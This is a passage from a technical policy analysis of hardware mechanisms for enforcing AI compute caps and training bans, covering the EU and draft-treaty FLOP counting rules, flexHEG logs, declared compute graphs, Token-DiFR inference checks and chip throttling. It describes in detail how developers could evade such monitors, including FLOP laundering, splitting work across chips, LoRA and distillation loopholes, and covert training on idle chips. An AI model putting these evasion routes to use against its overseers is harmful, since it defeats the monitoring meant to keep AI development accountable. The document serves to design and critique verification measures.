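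The Commission also uses two measures of compute. For the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, a provider adds up the cumulative compute as described above. For the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose, a provider counts only the compute that contributed directly to changing the weights. A provider could therefore correctly report two different figures for the same model.

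California has anticipated some of this difficulty. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that the criteria for reviewing the definitions in SB 53 include how complex it is to determine whether a model is covered and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

### One run, several totals

Even a single pre-training run with no synthetic data or failed experiments has no unique count. The European Commission offers providers two methods. The architecture-based method works from the design of the model. For a large language model in which every parameter takes part in every calculation, it gives

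*C* ≈ 6 · *P* · *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the developer trains the model. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token, which makes 2 FLOP, and a whole training step takes about three times as much.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens:

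6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The hardware-based method works from the chips. It multiplies the number of accelerators *N* by the time *L* for which they ran, their peak speed *H* and their average utilization *U*:

*C* = *N* · *L* · *H* · *U*.

Suppose the developer uses 1,000 H100s that achieve 40% of their peak speed, which is plausible for a large run. Training then takes 29.5 days, and the formula gives 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP again. A simple meter might record only how long the chips ran and count FLOP as if they ran at peak speed. This leaves out *U* and gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the run would exceed a cap of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the meter's count but not by the formula.

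The elapsed-time count also depends on how well the developer tunes its software. If the developer raised utilization above about 50%, it would train the same model in less time and come in under the cap. A regulator might accept this, since counting at peak speed never underestimates the work and is hard to manipulate. The regulator would then have to set the cap higher to compensate, and a developer with efficient software could train a larger model under that cap than one with poor software.

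Putting *U* back into the formula doesn't fully solve the problem, because "utilization" has more than one meaning. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports utilization as the share of time during which any kernel was running. A chip can show nearly 100% on that measure while performing 40% of the operations it could. A provider who used that reading in the formula would report about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith.

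Numeric precision adds another ambiguity. Developers increasingly train with 8-bit numbers, which take up half the space of 16-bit ones, and an H100 processes them about twice as fast. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Scher and colleagues use a more careful rule: the count is either the total number of operations or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If the equivalent is proportional to the number of bits, *n* operations on *b*-bit numbers count as

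*n* × max(1, *b*/16).

An 8-bit operation counts as one, and a 32-bit operation counts as two. This rule removes any advantage from switching to 8 bits. The table shows that other conventions would not remove it for the 70-billion-parameter model, assuming both formats run at 40% of peak speed.

| Method | 16-bit training | 8-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, each operation counts as one | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
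| Formula, in 16-bit equivalents | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Elapsed time at 16-bit peak speed | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Elapsed time at peak speed for the format used | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

If a regulator wrote only "2 × 10²⁴ FLOP" and left the rest to the programmer, the programmer could implement any row of this table, and a proof of the code would succeed in each case.

To save memory, developers often discard results from the forward pass and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. If the developer repeats the whole forward pass, a counter on the chip would show about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the example run. The Commission excludes this extra work, so a device that reads the counter directly would overstate the legal total by a third. The formula can produce a larger error for sparse mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.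 If the example model used only 14 billion of its 70 billion parameters for each token, putting all 70 billion into the formula would overstate the compute fivefold. The Commission recommends the formula only for dense models, which use all their parameters for each token.

Because of difficulties like these, the Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used 10²⁵. That tolerance is reasonable for a notification duty, since officials can ask questions and providers have to estimate compute before the large pre-training run starts, but it is much less suitable for a device that stops chips. The example run would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by less than 1%, so any realistic measurement error would determine whether the device allowed it.

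### Snapshots and declared compute graphs

All of these methods rely on the developer's own account of what its chips were doing. A developer could describe one large run as several unrelated ones, or claim that most of its chips were serving customers. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check such accounts, and the later designs build on it.

In Shavit's scheme, a chip takes a snapshot of its memory at random moments. It stores only a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the data. In practice, nobody can construct different data with the same fingerprint. During an audit, the developer has to produce the full snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and input data that took the computation from one snapshot to the next. The auditors can then work out how much training took place.

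The scheme is hard to cheat because the developer can't predict when the snapshots will happen, so it needs an explanation for every moment. Suppose it secretly uses 1% of a chip's time for a hidden run. The chance that 300 random snapshots all miss the hidden work is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and it falls further with every additional chip that takes part. However, checking the explanations takes skilled engineers a lot of time, and the auditors see the developer's weights, code and data, which a company would be reluctant to show a rival state. To reduce this exposure, the flexHEG designers mention keeping the logs on site and opening them only after an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder, or giving regulators access only after a delay.

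Declared compute graphs are an attempt to automate the audit. As the developer's software runs, it declares each basic operation to the guarantee processor, stating the type of operation, the blocks of memory it reads and writes, the dimensions of the data and the number format. The device can calculate the operation's FLOP from this declaration. For example, multiplying an *m* × *n* matrix by an *n* × *p* matrix takes about 2*mnp* FLOP. The number format lets the device apply whichever precision rule the law prescribes. Because the device also records which blocks each operation used, it can trace every result back to the operations that produced it.

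The guarantee processor then has to check that the declarations are true. If it can trust the accelerator to execute the kernels it receives, it can read the operations from the kernels. Otherwise, it can recompute a random part of each result and compare. This check takes little compute for matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, while recomputing one entry of the result takes about 8,000.

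Suppose a developer wants to reduce its compute count and declares that the matrices have an inner dimension of 1,024, a quarter of the real size. Each entry of the result is a sum of 4,096 products, but the guarantee processor would add only 1,024 of them. The two sums would almost certainly differ by much more than a rounding error. The check does have to allow for rounding, because accelerators can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different last digits.

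The check catches even occasional cheating fairly soon. Suppose an accelerator runs 10 kernels a second, the guarantee processor checks one kernel in a thousand, and the developer misdeclares 1% of all kernels. The processor then makes one check every 100 seconds, and one check in a hundred finds a false declaration, so detection takes about three hours on average. With a thousand accelerators, it would take about ten seconds.

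Recomputation doesn't reveal work that the developer never declared. An accelerator could return correct results for every declared operation and run undeclared work in its idle time. The guarantee processor would have to detect either that the chip was busier than the declarations imply or that a block of memory contained data with no declared origin. Tracing origins is more precise, but it requires the device to monitor every write to memory and every transfer. The checks also have to happen before the accelerator overwrites the inputs, which could slow it down or rule out some common optimizations.

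The logs for one chip are small. The flexHEG designers estimate 10 kernels a second at about 1 kilobyte each, or 10 kilobytes a second. A chip would write about 47 gigabytes at that rate in the 54 days over which Meta recorded interruptions to Llama 3 training. But an operation on one accelerator can depend on operations on all the others, so a complete graph has to cover the whole cluster. The graph would grow by 1 gigabyte a second with 100,000 accelerators and by 10 gigabytes a second with a million, which is faster than a solid-state drive can write. No single guarantee processor could keep a full copy, and most checks on large clusters would have to be split among the devices.

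### Adding up the count across accelerators

Compute caps are an exception, because a device doesn't need the whole graph to enforce one. It needs only the number of operations that could have influenced the data on its own chip. The flexHEG design keeps this number in a short log with one entry for each accelerator that contributed:

1. Each accelerator switches off and on again, which clears its memory.
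2. The guarantee processor creates a new session number for the accelerator and sets its FLOP count to 0. The count then rises with every operation.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another, the guarantee processor attaches its entire log to the data.
4. The receiving guarantee processor adds any sources that are missing from its own log. For sources that it already has, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

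The total compute for any piece of data is the sum of the entries in its log. Separate entries for each accelerator are necessary to avoid double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each device kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, B's log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A already has the entry for its own 2,000, so it adds only B's 1,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000.

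This design solves the problem from the last section, where a monitor with only its own chip's history could not enforce a limit on a total across chips. The missing information now arrives with the data. Let *Lᵢ(s)* be the entry for source *s* in the log of accelerator *i*. The invariant to prove is:

*Lᵢ(s)* is at least the number of FLOP by *s* that could have influenced anything in *i*'s memory.

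The invariant holds at the start, when the memory is empty. A local operation raises the accelerator's own entry by the right amount. When data arrive, taking the higher of the two entries for each accelerator covers both the old influences and the new ones. A gate can therefore compare the sum of the entries with the cap before each operation, so each device can enforce the cap by itself as a safety property. If two groups of chips had each used 60% of the limit on separate work, neither could use the other's results, because the sum would reach 120%.

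The log stays small enough to send. Each entry takes 28 bytes, 16 for the session number and 12 for the count, so a million sources need about 30 megabytes. By comparison, accelerators typically exchange gigabytes. If an accelerator fails during a run, the others keep its last known entry in their logs and carry on.

The count could still be wrong if an accelerator begins to send a long stream of data while it is still calculating the rest, because the log at the front of the stream would be out of date by the end. The guarantee processor can add an allowance for the extra operations in advance and stop the stream if the accelerator exceeds it. The local count is a more basic weakness, because the design does not specify whether it comes from performance counters, the kernel code or an estimate based on power use. An estimate based on power use could be wrong by a large margin, and the proof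 of the invariant would assume it was correct.

Data from outside the cluster cause the greatest difficulty. The restart trick from the last section would still work if a developer could load the saved weights as if they were ordinary training data. The flexHEG designers call this FLOP laundering and propose two defences. In one, the guarantee processor records a hash of all incoming data, and an auditor later confirms that the data matching the hash came from people, perhaps by checking random samples against their sources. In the other, data may enter only after a long delay, and an auditor or a public blockchain containing the hash could show how long the data have existed. The designers calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a delay of three months, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

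Many legitimate uses can't wait three months. A chatbot has to process its users' messages immediately, and a developer may want to train on last week's news. The design would therefore let in small amounts of unexplained data without delay and keep a running total. Weights are usually too large to enter this way. The 70-billion-parameter model's weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

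### Where the device and the law count differently

The flexHEG count covers all computation that could have influenced a result, which is usually more than the law includes. If a chip spends a week running a finished model and then joins a training run without restarting, the week's work counts towards the new model. Likewise, if a developer abandons a run and starts again from random weights on the same chips, the old operations remain in the log until someone restarts the machines. Restarting removes them, which matches the Commission's exclusion of failed experiments but not the draft treaty, which would have counted the failed run as a run in its own right.

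Restarting chips to get rid of irrelevant work is inconvenient but possible. It becomes a loophole only if something useful survives the restart, which the checks on outside data are meant to prevent.

For synthetic data, the flexHEG count can be too low. Suppose 100 accelerators each generate and score one sample, and only the best 10 send their samples to the training cluster. The logs of those 10 arrive with the samples, but the other 90 send nothing, so the total omits their work. The European Commission would count the compute used by all 100. The flexHEG designers acknowledge this exception and give failed attempts at synthetic reasoning traces as an example. If a single accelerator generated all 100 samples one after another, its log would include every attempt. A developer could therefore lower its count by spreading the same work over more chips, and reinforcement learning would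 provide many opportunities to do so.

A programmer could close this gap by requiring every accelerator in a declared group to report its count at regular intervals, whether or not it has sent any data. That would match the Commission's rule more closely, but the device would need a definition of which accelerators belong to the group.

### Continued training

A count is useful only if it stays with the weights after the run ends. In the flexHEG design, data that leave the system can carry a signed certificate with the detailed log. If the developer later resumes training, the guarantee processor could check the signature, confirm that the weights match the certificate and continue the count from the logged entries instead of starting at zero.

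The developer might prefer to lose the certificate. The weights would then be 140 gigabytes of unexplained data, and the device would require an audit or a delay. A certificate can also become useless by accident. If it identifies the weights by their hash, it no longer matches them after a single bit changes. Developers routinely convert weights from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to make models cheaper to run, which changes nearly all of the bits. The conversion would have to take place inside the enclosure to keep the certificate usable.

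Small modifications are harder to track. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. For an 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix, a common configuration adds two thin matrices with 262,144 numbers in total, or 0.4% of the original. Adding parameters at this scale to every matrix of the 70-billion-parameter model would take roughly half a gigabyte, which might fit within the allowance for unexplained data. The compute used to train them could then go uncounted.

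The draft treaty's bans apply to each training run, and its definitions do not specify whether the compute of successive runs on the same weights is added together. A developer could pre-train a model with just under 10²⁴ FLOP and then do ten post-training runs of just under 10²³ FLOP each, nearly doubling the total compute. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs, since each exceeds 10²² FLOP, but a device programmed only with the numerical limits would allow them all.

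In the EU, further training by the same provider counts as part of the same model, because the European Commission treats all development after the large pre-training run starts as one lifecycle. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and three companies in turn each add 0.9 × 10²⁵. The final model took 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, but none of the three companies crossed the one-third threshold. A flexHEG log would record the full total if each company passed on the certificate.

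### Merged models

Developers can also combine models without further training, for example by averaging the weights of two versions. The averaging takes a negligible number of operations, but the merged model can have abilities from both.

The European Commission counts the training compute of all the combined models, but doesn't specify what happens when they share an ancestor. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, fine-tunes two copies with 10²³ each and averages them. Adding the totals of the two copies gives 2.2 × 10²⁴, but the developer performed only 1.2 × 10²⁴. The flexHEG log gives the correct total, because the pre-training entries appear in both copies' logs but count only once.

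The log that makes the count accurate also reveals how many accelerators took part and how much each contributed, which a developer may regard as a trade secret. A receipt that states only that a total is below a limit *L* would hide these details. However, a device that combines two such receipts cannot determine whether the models share an ancestor, so it can conclude only that the combined total is below 2*L*. To keep counts exact, the guarantee processors would have to send each other the full logs, encrypted, and shorten them only when issuing a receipt to an outsider.

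The draft treaty probably doesn't count averaging two models' parameters as a training run. It defines a training run as a process that optimizes parameters through gradient-based or other search and learning methods, and averaging involves no search. A developer could therefore legally combine two models, each trained with just under 10²⁴ FLOP, into one that took nearly twice that much compute in total.

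### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the training compute. Distillation is the easiest way for a model to gain capability that its compute count doesn't reflect.

Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It generates 1 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, since each token needs only a forward pass at 2 FLOP per parameter. The developer then trains a student with 8 billion parameters on this text, which takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. The student's count depends on which of these three figures the rule includes:

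| What the rule includes | Student's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Student's training only, as in the draft treaty | 4.8 × 10²² |
| Plus generation of private synthetic data, as in the EU guidelines | 8.5 × 10²³ |
| Plus the teacher's training, as in the flexHEG log | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |

The largest total is more than 600 times the smallest. As the EU guidelines are worded, the developer could move from the second row to the first by publishing the generated text, because the compute used to generate public synthetic data does not count.

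Lawyers have read the EU rules differently. *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) concludes that a distilled version carries the compute of the original model, and so remains a general-purpose model if the original was one. This fits the idea of a single lifecycle. But the annex to the guidelines expressly allows providers to leave out the compute used to train the parent model, even when the parent is an earlier version of the same model. A programmer writing the specification would need an official answer before deciding whether to count the parent's compute.

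Scher and colleagues rely on other controls. Their draft restricts runs above 10²² FLOP to approved techniques, and its list of relevant methods includes data generation. Developers also have to give inspectors access to all their training data. These rules would cover the student in the example, so inspectors could refuse it even though its count is far below the banned level. The rules would not cover a student trained with less than 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues consider models of that size harmless with current algorithms, though they note that this could change.

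The flexHEG log avoids the undercount by including the teacher's compute, but it can block harmless work. If a company used the same teacher to label a million customer emails as complaints or enquiries, and then trained a tiny classifier on the labels with 10¹⁸ FLOP, its log would show 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A device with a cap of 10²⁵ would stop the training. A programmer could exempt small amounts of teacher output, but the threshold for the exemption would have to depend on how much ability a given amount of text can transfer, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

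The log also tracks a teacher model only while its outputs stay within the monitored system. A developer could get a teacher's outputs from another company's chatbot, or from a model that someone else runs on chips without guarantee processors. The text would enter the log as outside data, and an auditor would have to determine whether people or a model wrote it, which may be impossible.

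## Writing a rule that separates training from inference

A ban on training avoids the counting problems of a compute cap. A country or company could keep running finished models but could not make new ones, and the guarantee processor would only have to detect training. The rule therefore needs a definition of training that the processor can apply to events on a chip.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how inspectors could check a much wider ban that also covers AI research, and treats telling training from inference as the simple case. Most realistic restrictions on research would be harder to enforce by classifying chip activity, because "ease of classification depends on how restrictions are defined". But even a plain ban on training could use several definitions, which would classify some common activities differently.

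### Four definitions of training

A regulator could define training by whether a run changes the stored weights, includes a backward pass or uses an optimizer, or by the run's purpose. The table applies each definition to seven activities.

| Activity | Changes stored weights | Has a backward pass | Uses an optimizer | Aims at a better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning | no | yes | yes | yes |
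| Gradient-free fine-tuning | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Averaging two versions of a model | yes | no | no | yes |
| Generating text for another model to learn from | no | no | no | yes |
| Converting a finished model to 8-bit numbers | yes | no | no | no |
| Using gradients to find which words influenced an answer | no | yes | no | no |
| Using gradient steps to find a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards | no | yes | yes | no |

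Most people would consider LoRA a form of training, but a rule that defines training as changing the stored weights misses it because LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged. The same rule counts converting the weights to 8-bit numbers as training, even though the model learns nothing from it. A programmer could make the rule cover LoRA by defining weights as any stored numbers that the model multiplies its input by, which would include the parameters LoRA adds.

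However, the wider definition also covers the model's cache. As a language model writes an answer, the chip adds intermediate results for each token (a word fragment) to this cache and multiplies later data by them, so every chatbot conversation would count as training. If the rule exempted the cache, a developer could train a set of cache entries and place them ahead of every user's prompt. This technique, called prefix tuning, changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights.

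Learning during use makes training even harder to separate from inference. Someone who pastes 200 worked examples into a prompt can teach a model a task for one conversation, and few regulators would want to forbid that. A company that attaches the same examples to every customer's request gets some of the benefit of fine-tuning. Some experimental models update a small part of their weights as they read, so a rule against changing stored weights would stop them from answering questions.

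A rule about backward passes covers LoRA, but it also covers explaining a model's answers and testing its safeguards, which regulators would probably want to encourage. Both activities use the backward pass to measure how the output depends on the input, and neither changes the model.

The rule misses gradient-free methods such as evolution strategies. The developer makes *n* copies of the weights *w*, adds different random noise *εᵢ* to each copy, scaled by a small number *σ*, and runs every copy on the same task. If copy *i* gets the score *rᵢ*, the update is

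*w* ← *w* + (*η* / *nσ*) · Σ *rᵢεᵢ*.

The update moves the weights towards the noise added to the copies with high scores. Each accelerator only runs a model and returns a score. The method is inefficient because each noisy copy gives one score for one random direction, while a backward pass gives the slope for every weight at once, using about twice the compute of a forward pass. Pre-training a large model this way would probably take far too much compute. Fine-tuning needs smaller changes, so the threat is more realistic there.

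A rule about optimizers has a different weakness. The optimizer update is such a small part of training that a developer could send the gradients to the host CPU and update the weights there, leaving no optimizer to detect on the accelerator. In its simplest form, the update takes 2 FLOP per weight, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP for a model with 70 billion parameters. Calculating the gradient from a batch of a million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, three million times as much. The rule would also catch engineers who use gradient descent for other purposes, such as reconstructing an image from a medical scan.

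Defining training by a run's purpose comes closest to what a regulator means, and an inspector who can read documents and interview engineers could apply that definition. A device can't, because it has only the history so far and the purpose can depend on a later decision. For example, a company's chatbot might serve customers for six months before the company decides to train its next model on the transcripts. The chips were doing ordinary inference when they produced that text. The definition would also count tests of a finished model as training if the developer ran them to decide what the next version needs, even if nobody ever trains that version.

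Joining the first three definitions with "or" would catch every kind of training in the table except generating text for another model. It would also catch all three harmless activities in the last rows.

### How much of a reinforcement-learning run is training

Reinforcement learning creates a larger gap, because much of the run is inference under any definition based on the operations. Take a developer who has a model write 16 answers to each prompt, scores them, and trains on the best one. Let *N* be the number of parameters and suppose that all the answers have the same length. Generating a token takes about 2*N* FLOP and training on one takes about 6*N*. For each token of answer length, the run uses

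16 × 2*N* = 32*N* for generation and 6*N* for training.

Generation is therefore 32/38 of the total, or 84%, and a rule that counts only gradient steps covers the other 16%. In general, if the model writes *k* answers and the developer trains on *m* of them, the inference share is *k*/(*k* + 3*m*).

The share of chip time is higher still, because a model generates tokens one after another, which leaves much of an accelerator's arithmetic capacity unused. In *DiFR*, a paper on checking inference, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) put the throughput of processing a whole text at once at 3 to 5 times that of generating it. Training also processes whole texts at once, so the last column of this table assumes that an accelerator performs four times as many FLOP a second in training as in generation.

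| Answers written | Answers used for training | Inference share of FLOP | Inference share of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 84% | 96% |
| 16 | 4 | 57% | 84% |
| 16 | 16 | 25% | 57% |
| 64 | 1 | 96% | 99% |

Many reinforcement-learning methods also learn from the bad answers, which puts them nearer the third row. The share in a real run depends on the method, so a regulator could not assume either extreme.

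These shares can determine whether a run exceeds a numerical limit. The draft treaty's cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training covers reinforcement learning but not the generation of synthetic data. A run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP with the same shares as the first row uses only 7.9 × 10²² FLOP for gradient steps. A programmer would stop this run if they treated the 16 answers as part of the reinforcement learning, but allow it if they treated them as synthetic data.

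The work is also easy to divide. Suppose a developer has 1,000 accelerators for the run in the first row. About 955 could generate answers while the other 45 did the training. An inference-only rule on the 955 would not stop them, since they would run a model and return text, as they would for customers. Only the 45 would break a ban on training, and the developer could keep them somewhere else.

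This weakens one of Scher's arguments. Scher expects that violators with small secret data centres would want to use large monitored ones for training, because training takes so much compute. Inspectors could then review the code there for methods from forbidden research. That works for pre-training, but in the 16-answer run, inference is the part that needs a lot of compute, and a violator could run it on monitored chips without submitting any training code.

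### Bans on particular kinds of training

A rule that forbids only some training is even harder for a device to check, because permitted and forbidden runs both have backward passes and optimizers and may differ only in a few lines of code. Scher proposes that inspectors require developers to submit their training code, and that automated tools look for methods that are new and relevant to frontier AI. The tools could report only their findings, so that inspectors never read the rest of the code.

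Small experiments would escape such a review. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP, for about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Other wordings restrict the training data instead of the computation. One of Scher's examples would limit coding tokens to 5% of a model's training data, to prevent models that can automate AI research. A device could check this rule with a classifier that identifies code, if it could also establish which data the developer actually used. Scher notes that methods for proving this need more research.

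### Specifying inference instead

A programmer can avoid defining training by defining the only thing a chip may do. Let *w₀* be the weights of an approved model, *xᵢ* a user's request and *sᵢ* the random seed that determines which word fragments the software picks. The specification is then

*yᵢ* = *f*(*w₀*, *xᵢ*, *sᵢ*) for every output *yᵢ*,

where *f* is the ordinary procedure for running the model. Each output has to depend on the approved weights, the current request and the seed, and on nothing else. Once a developer changes the weights, adds LoRA parameters or inserts trained cache entries, the outputs no longer satisfy the equation. The specification excludes all of these without naming them, and it is a safety property, since any violation is a definite wrong output.

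The specification still allows a model to generate text for another model to learn from, because those outputs are correct. It also allows worked examples in the prompt, since they are part of *xᵢ*. It doesn't prevent a chip from serving correct answers and training a different model when it would otherwise be idle. Preventing that requires a further condition that the chip does no other work. Several proposals enforce parts of this specification.

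### Lists of approved models

The guarantee processor could calculate a hash of the weights when the operator loads them and compare it with a list. Scher considers an allowlist that permits only the models on it, a blocklist that prohibits only the models on it, and a rule that permits all models below a certain size.

A blocklist of hashes would be almost useless, because an operator could get any model past it by changing one bit of one weight. With an allowlist, the same change makes the chip refuse to run the model, so an error blocks a model rather than letting it through. Scher also favours an allowlist, but on the grounds that nobody can reliably show what a model is unable to do.

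A size limit is easy to check but measures the wrong thing. The 8-billion-parameter student in the distillation example takes up 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it would pass a 10-gigabyte limit.

If the device calculates the hash only when the weights arrive, the operator can load an approved model and train it in place. To prevent this, the device would have to lock the memory holding the weights against changes for as long as the model runs. A verified program could then prove that the locked memory holds an approved model, but not that the accelerator uses those weights, or uses only those. For example, the operator could keep LoRA parameters in unlocked memory among the intermediate results.

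Honest users would face delays and have fewer models to choose from. Each 8-bit, 4-bit or fine-tuned version of a model would need its own entry. A hospital that trains a small model on its own scans would need permission to run it. The approving body would also have to decide which models are safe. Scher lists filtering the training data, making models forget dangerous skills, training them to refuse harmful requests, and testing them, and finds that all have significant robustness problems.

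Scher adds that chips would have difficulty attesting which model they are running, because the hardware and software around them are proprietary. The closest precedent is digital rights management, the technology meant to stop people from copying films and music, and it has a poor record.

### Recomputing served answers

An inspector could instead test the equation directly by rerunning the approved model and comparing the results with some of the answers a provider has served. But even if the provider is honest, the answers rarely match exactly, because rounding errors vary with how many requests an accelerator processes together. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one large model, given the same prompt 1,000 times with no randomness in its choice of words, produced 80 different answers.

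Their method, Token-DiFR, gets around this by fixing the random seed. For each possible next token, a model produces a score ℓ. The sampling software adds random noise *g*, multiplied by a temperature setting *T*, and picks the token with the highest sum ℓ + *Tg*. The inspector knows the seed and so can reproduce the noise exactly. The steps are:

1. The inspector feeds the prompt and the served answer into a trusted copy of the model, all at once.
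2. For each position, the trusted copy gives the scores, and the inspector adds the same noise that the provider should have used.
3. The inspector subtracts the sum for the served token from the highest sum. The result is 0 if the provider chose the token that the inspector would have chosen, and grows with the size of the disagreement.
4. The inspector caps very large differences, averages over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set on honest hardware.

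More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and inspector. Tokens that differed usually had only two or three plausible alternatives, so a provider has little freedom to serve something else. Within 300 tokens, the score almost perfectly distinguished a model the provider had secretly compressed to 4 bits from one served as claimed.

The check got weaker when honest providers used different chips. For one model, Karvonen and colleagues could not easily detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest group included both A100 and H200 accelerators, because the two chips already differ. Their experiments covered compression, sampling errors and simulated software bugs. A lightly fine-tuned model may differ from the original less than a compressed one does, so a training ban would need separate tests with fine-tuned models.

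Two alternatives have other drawbacks. A provider can send compressed fingerprints of the model's internal state, which reveal the use of a 4-bit model after only two tokens. But a provider could write any text it liked, run the model over it and submit valid fingerprints, so they don't prove that the model generated the text. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove a computation correct without revealing the weights, give the strongest guarantee but are far too slow. By an extrapolation that Karvonen and colleagues quote, proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation.

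Token-DiFR needs little compute by comparison. It adds no work for the provider, and an inspector who rechecks 1% of answers needs 0.2–0.3% of the chip time the provider spent generating all of them, because processing a finished text is 3 to 5 times faster than generating it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a related check that would run on a separate, isolated server without slowing the service and would have a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

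Users would mainly lose privacy, since somebody has to process their prompts a second time. To pass the check, honest providers would also have to run their software correctly. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some companies serving the Kimi K2 model reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version on a coarse measure, and a bug in Anthropic's service went unnoticed for weeks. A device that stopped chips whenever outputs failed the check would have shut these services down, though none of them was training anything.

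The check also doesn't cover what the chips do in their spare time, just as declared compute graphs don't cover undeclared work. Serving the 70-billion-parameter model at 700,000 tokens a second takes about 10% of the peak FLOP of 1,000 H100s. An honest provider with ordinary software might need the whole cluster for this. A provider whose software reached 20% of peak could serve the same customers with 500 chips and train on the other 500. At 40% of peak, the training chips would perform 1.7 × 10²² FLOP a day and exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in about two months, while every served answer would still pass the inspector's check.

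### Restricted frameworks

A restricted framework closes the spare-time gap by letting developers reach the accelerator only through approved commands. The smallest useful set has two commands, one to load an approved model and one to generate an answer from a prompt and a seed. Neither command changes the weights after loading. A proof that the weights stay fixed is short because it only has to consider two kinds of event.

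Frameworks that give developers more freedom quickly lose this property. If developers may also multiply and add any matrices they choose, they could build the backward pass and the optimizer update from permitted commands.

The framework could forbid a program from multiplying two matrices if it calculated both from the input. This would rule out *δxᵀ*, the product that gives the gradient, but it would also stop ordinary language models from running, because attention, the part that relates each word to earlier words, multiplies two such matrices in every layer. The framework would therefore have to offer attention as a single fixed command, and its maintainers would have to add a command whenever developers invent a new kind of layer.

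Even the two-command version needs the list of approved models. If developers could load any weights, they could train with evolution strategies using only "load" and "generate". They would create the noisy copies on ordinary processors, load them one by one and score the answers elsewhere.

A company that only serves a standard model may lose little, but researchers would lose much more. They could not study a model's internal state, write faster kernels or try a new architecture until the maintainers approved the necessary commands. Petrie and Aarne's goals for flexHEG include interfering little with development and debugging, and a framework strict enough to make training impossible would probably fail that goal for researchers.

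### Chips that train slowly

A manufacturer could also build chips that run models well but train them badly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of this approach as medium and estimates that it is one to four years away. It lists chips from Groq and Amazon among those that already specialize in inference. Some current inference chips could be repurposed for training without much effort, so future ones would have to be deliberately designed to train inefficiently. Other current ones may already be unsuitable for training, for instance because they process operations in an inflexible order.

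*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, 2026) describes controls that slow a chip while it is working. They restrict how much of the cache a program can use, limit the rate of requests, add delays, or restrict access to parts of the memory. Cutting a resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%. The controls need fewer than about 10,000 extra one-bit storage elements and settle within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

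These controls only limit resources, so a separate mechanism has to determine when to apply them. They are milder than switching the chip off. If the device wrongly flagged an honest user, their work would slow down but continue.

A permanent limit on the right resource might slow training much more than inference, without anyone having to decide which one a chip is running. An H100 can perform about 330 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory. A server that writes one token for each of 64 users reads every 2-byte weight once and performs 128 FLOP with it, or 64 FLOP per byte. Its arithmetic units therefore wait for memory most of the time, and capping their speed at a fifth of peak would barely slow the server. Training runs that would otherwise reach 40% of peak would take at least twice as long. Slowing the memory instead would hurt the server more than the training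 runs.

Such a limit would provide no proof of what the chip did, and a developer with enough chips could make up for the lost speed. It would also do little to slow reinforcement learning. If the limit cut training speed by 80% and left generation speed unchanged, pre-training would take five times as long, but the 16-answer run would take only about 18% longer, since generation accounts for 96% of its chip time.

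A limit that slows training would also slow the processing of prompts, because a model processes a prompt all at once, with the same arithmetic-heavy computation as the forward pass in training. Honest users would notice this when they submit long documents.

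## Detecting disguised training from power and telemetry

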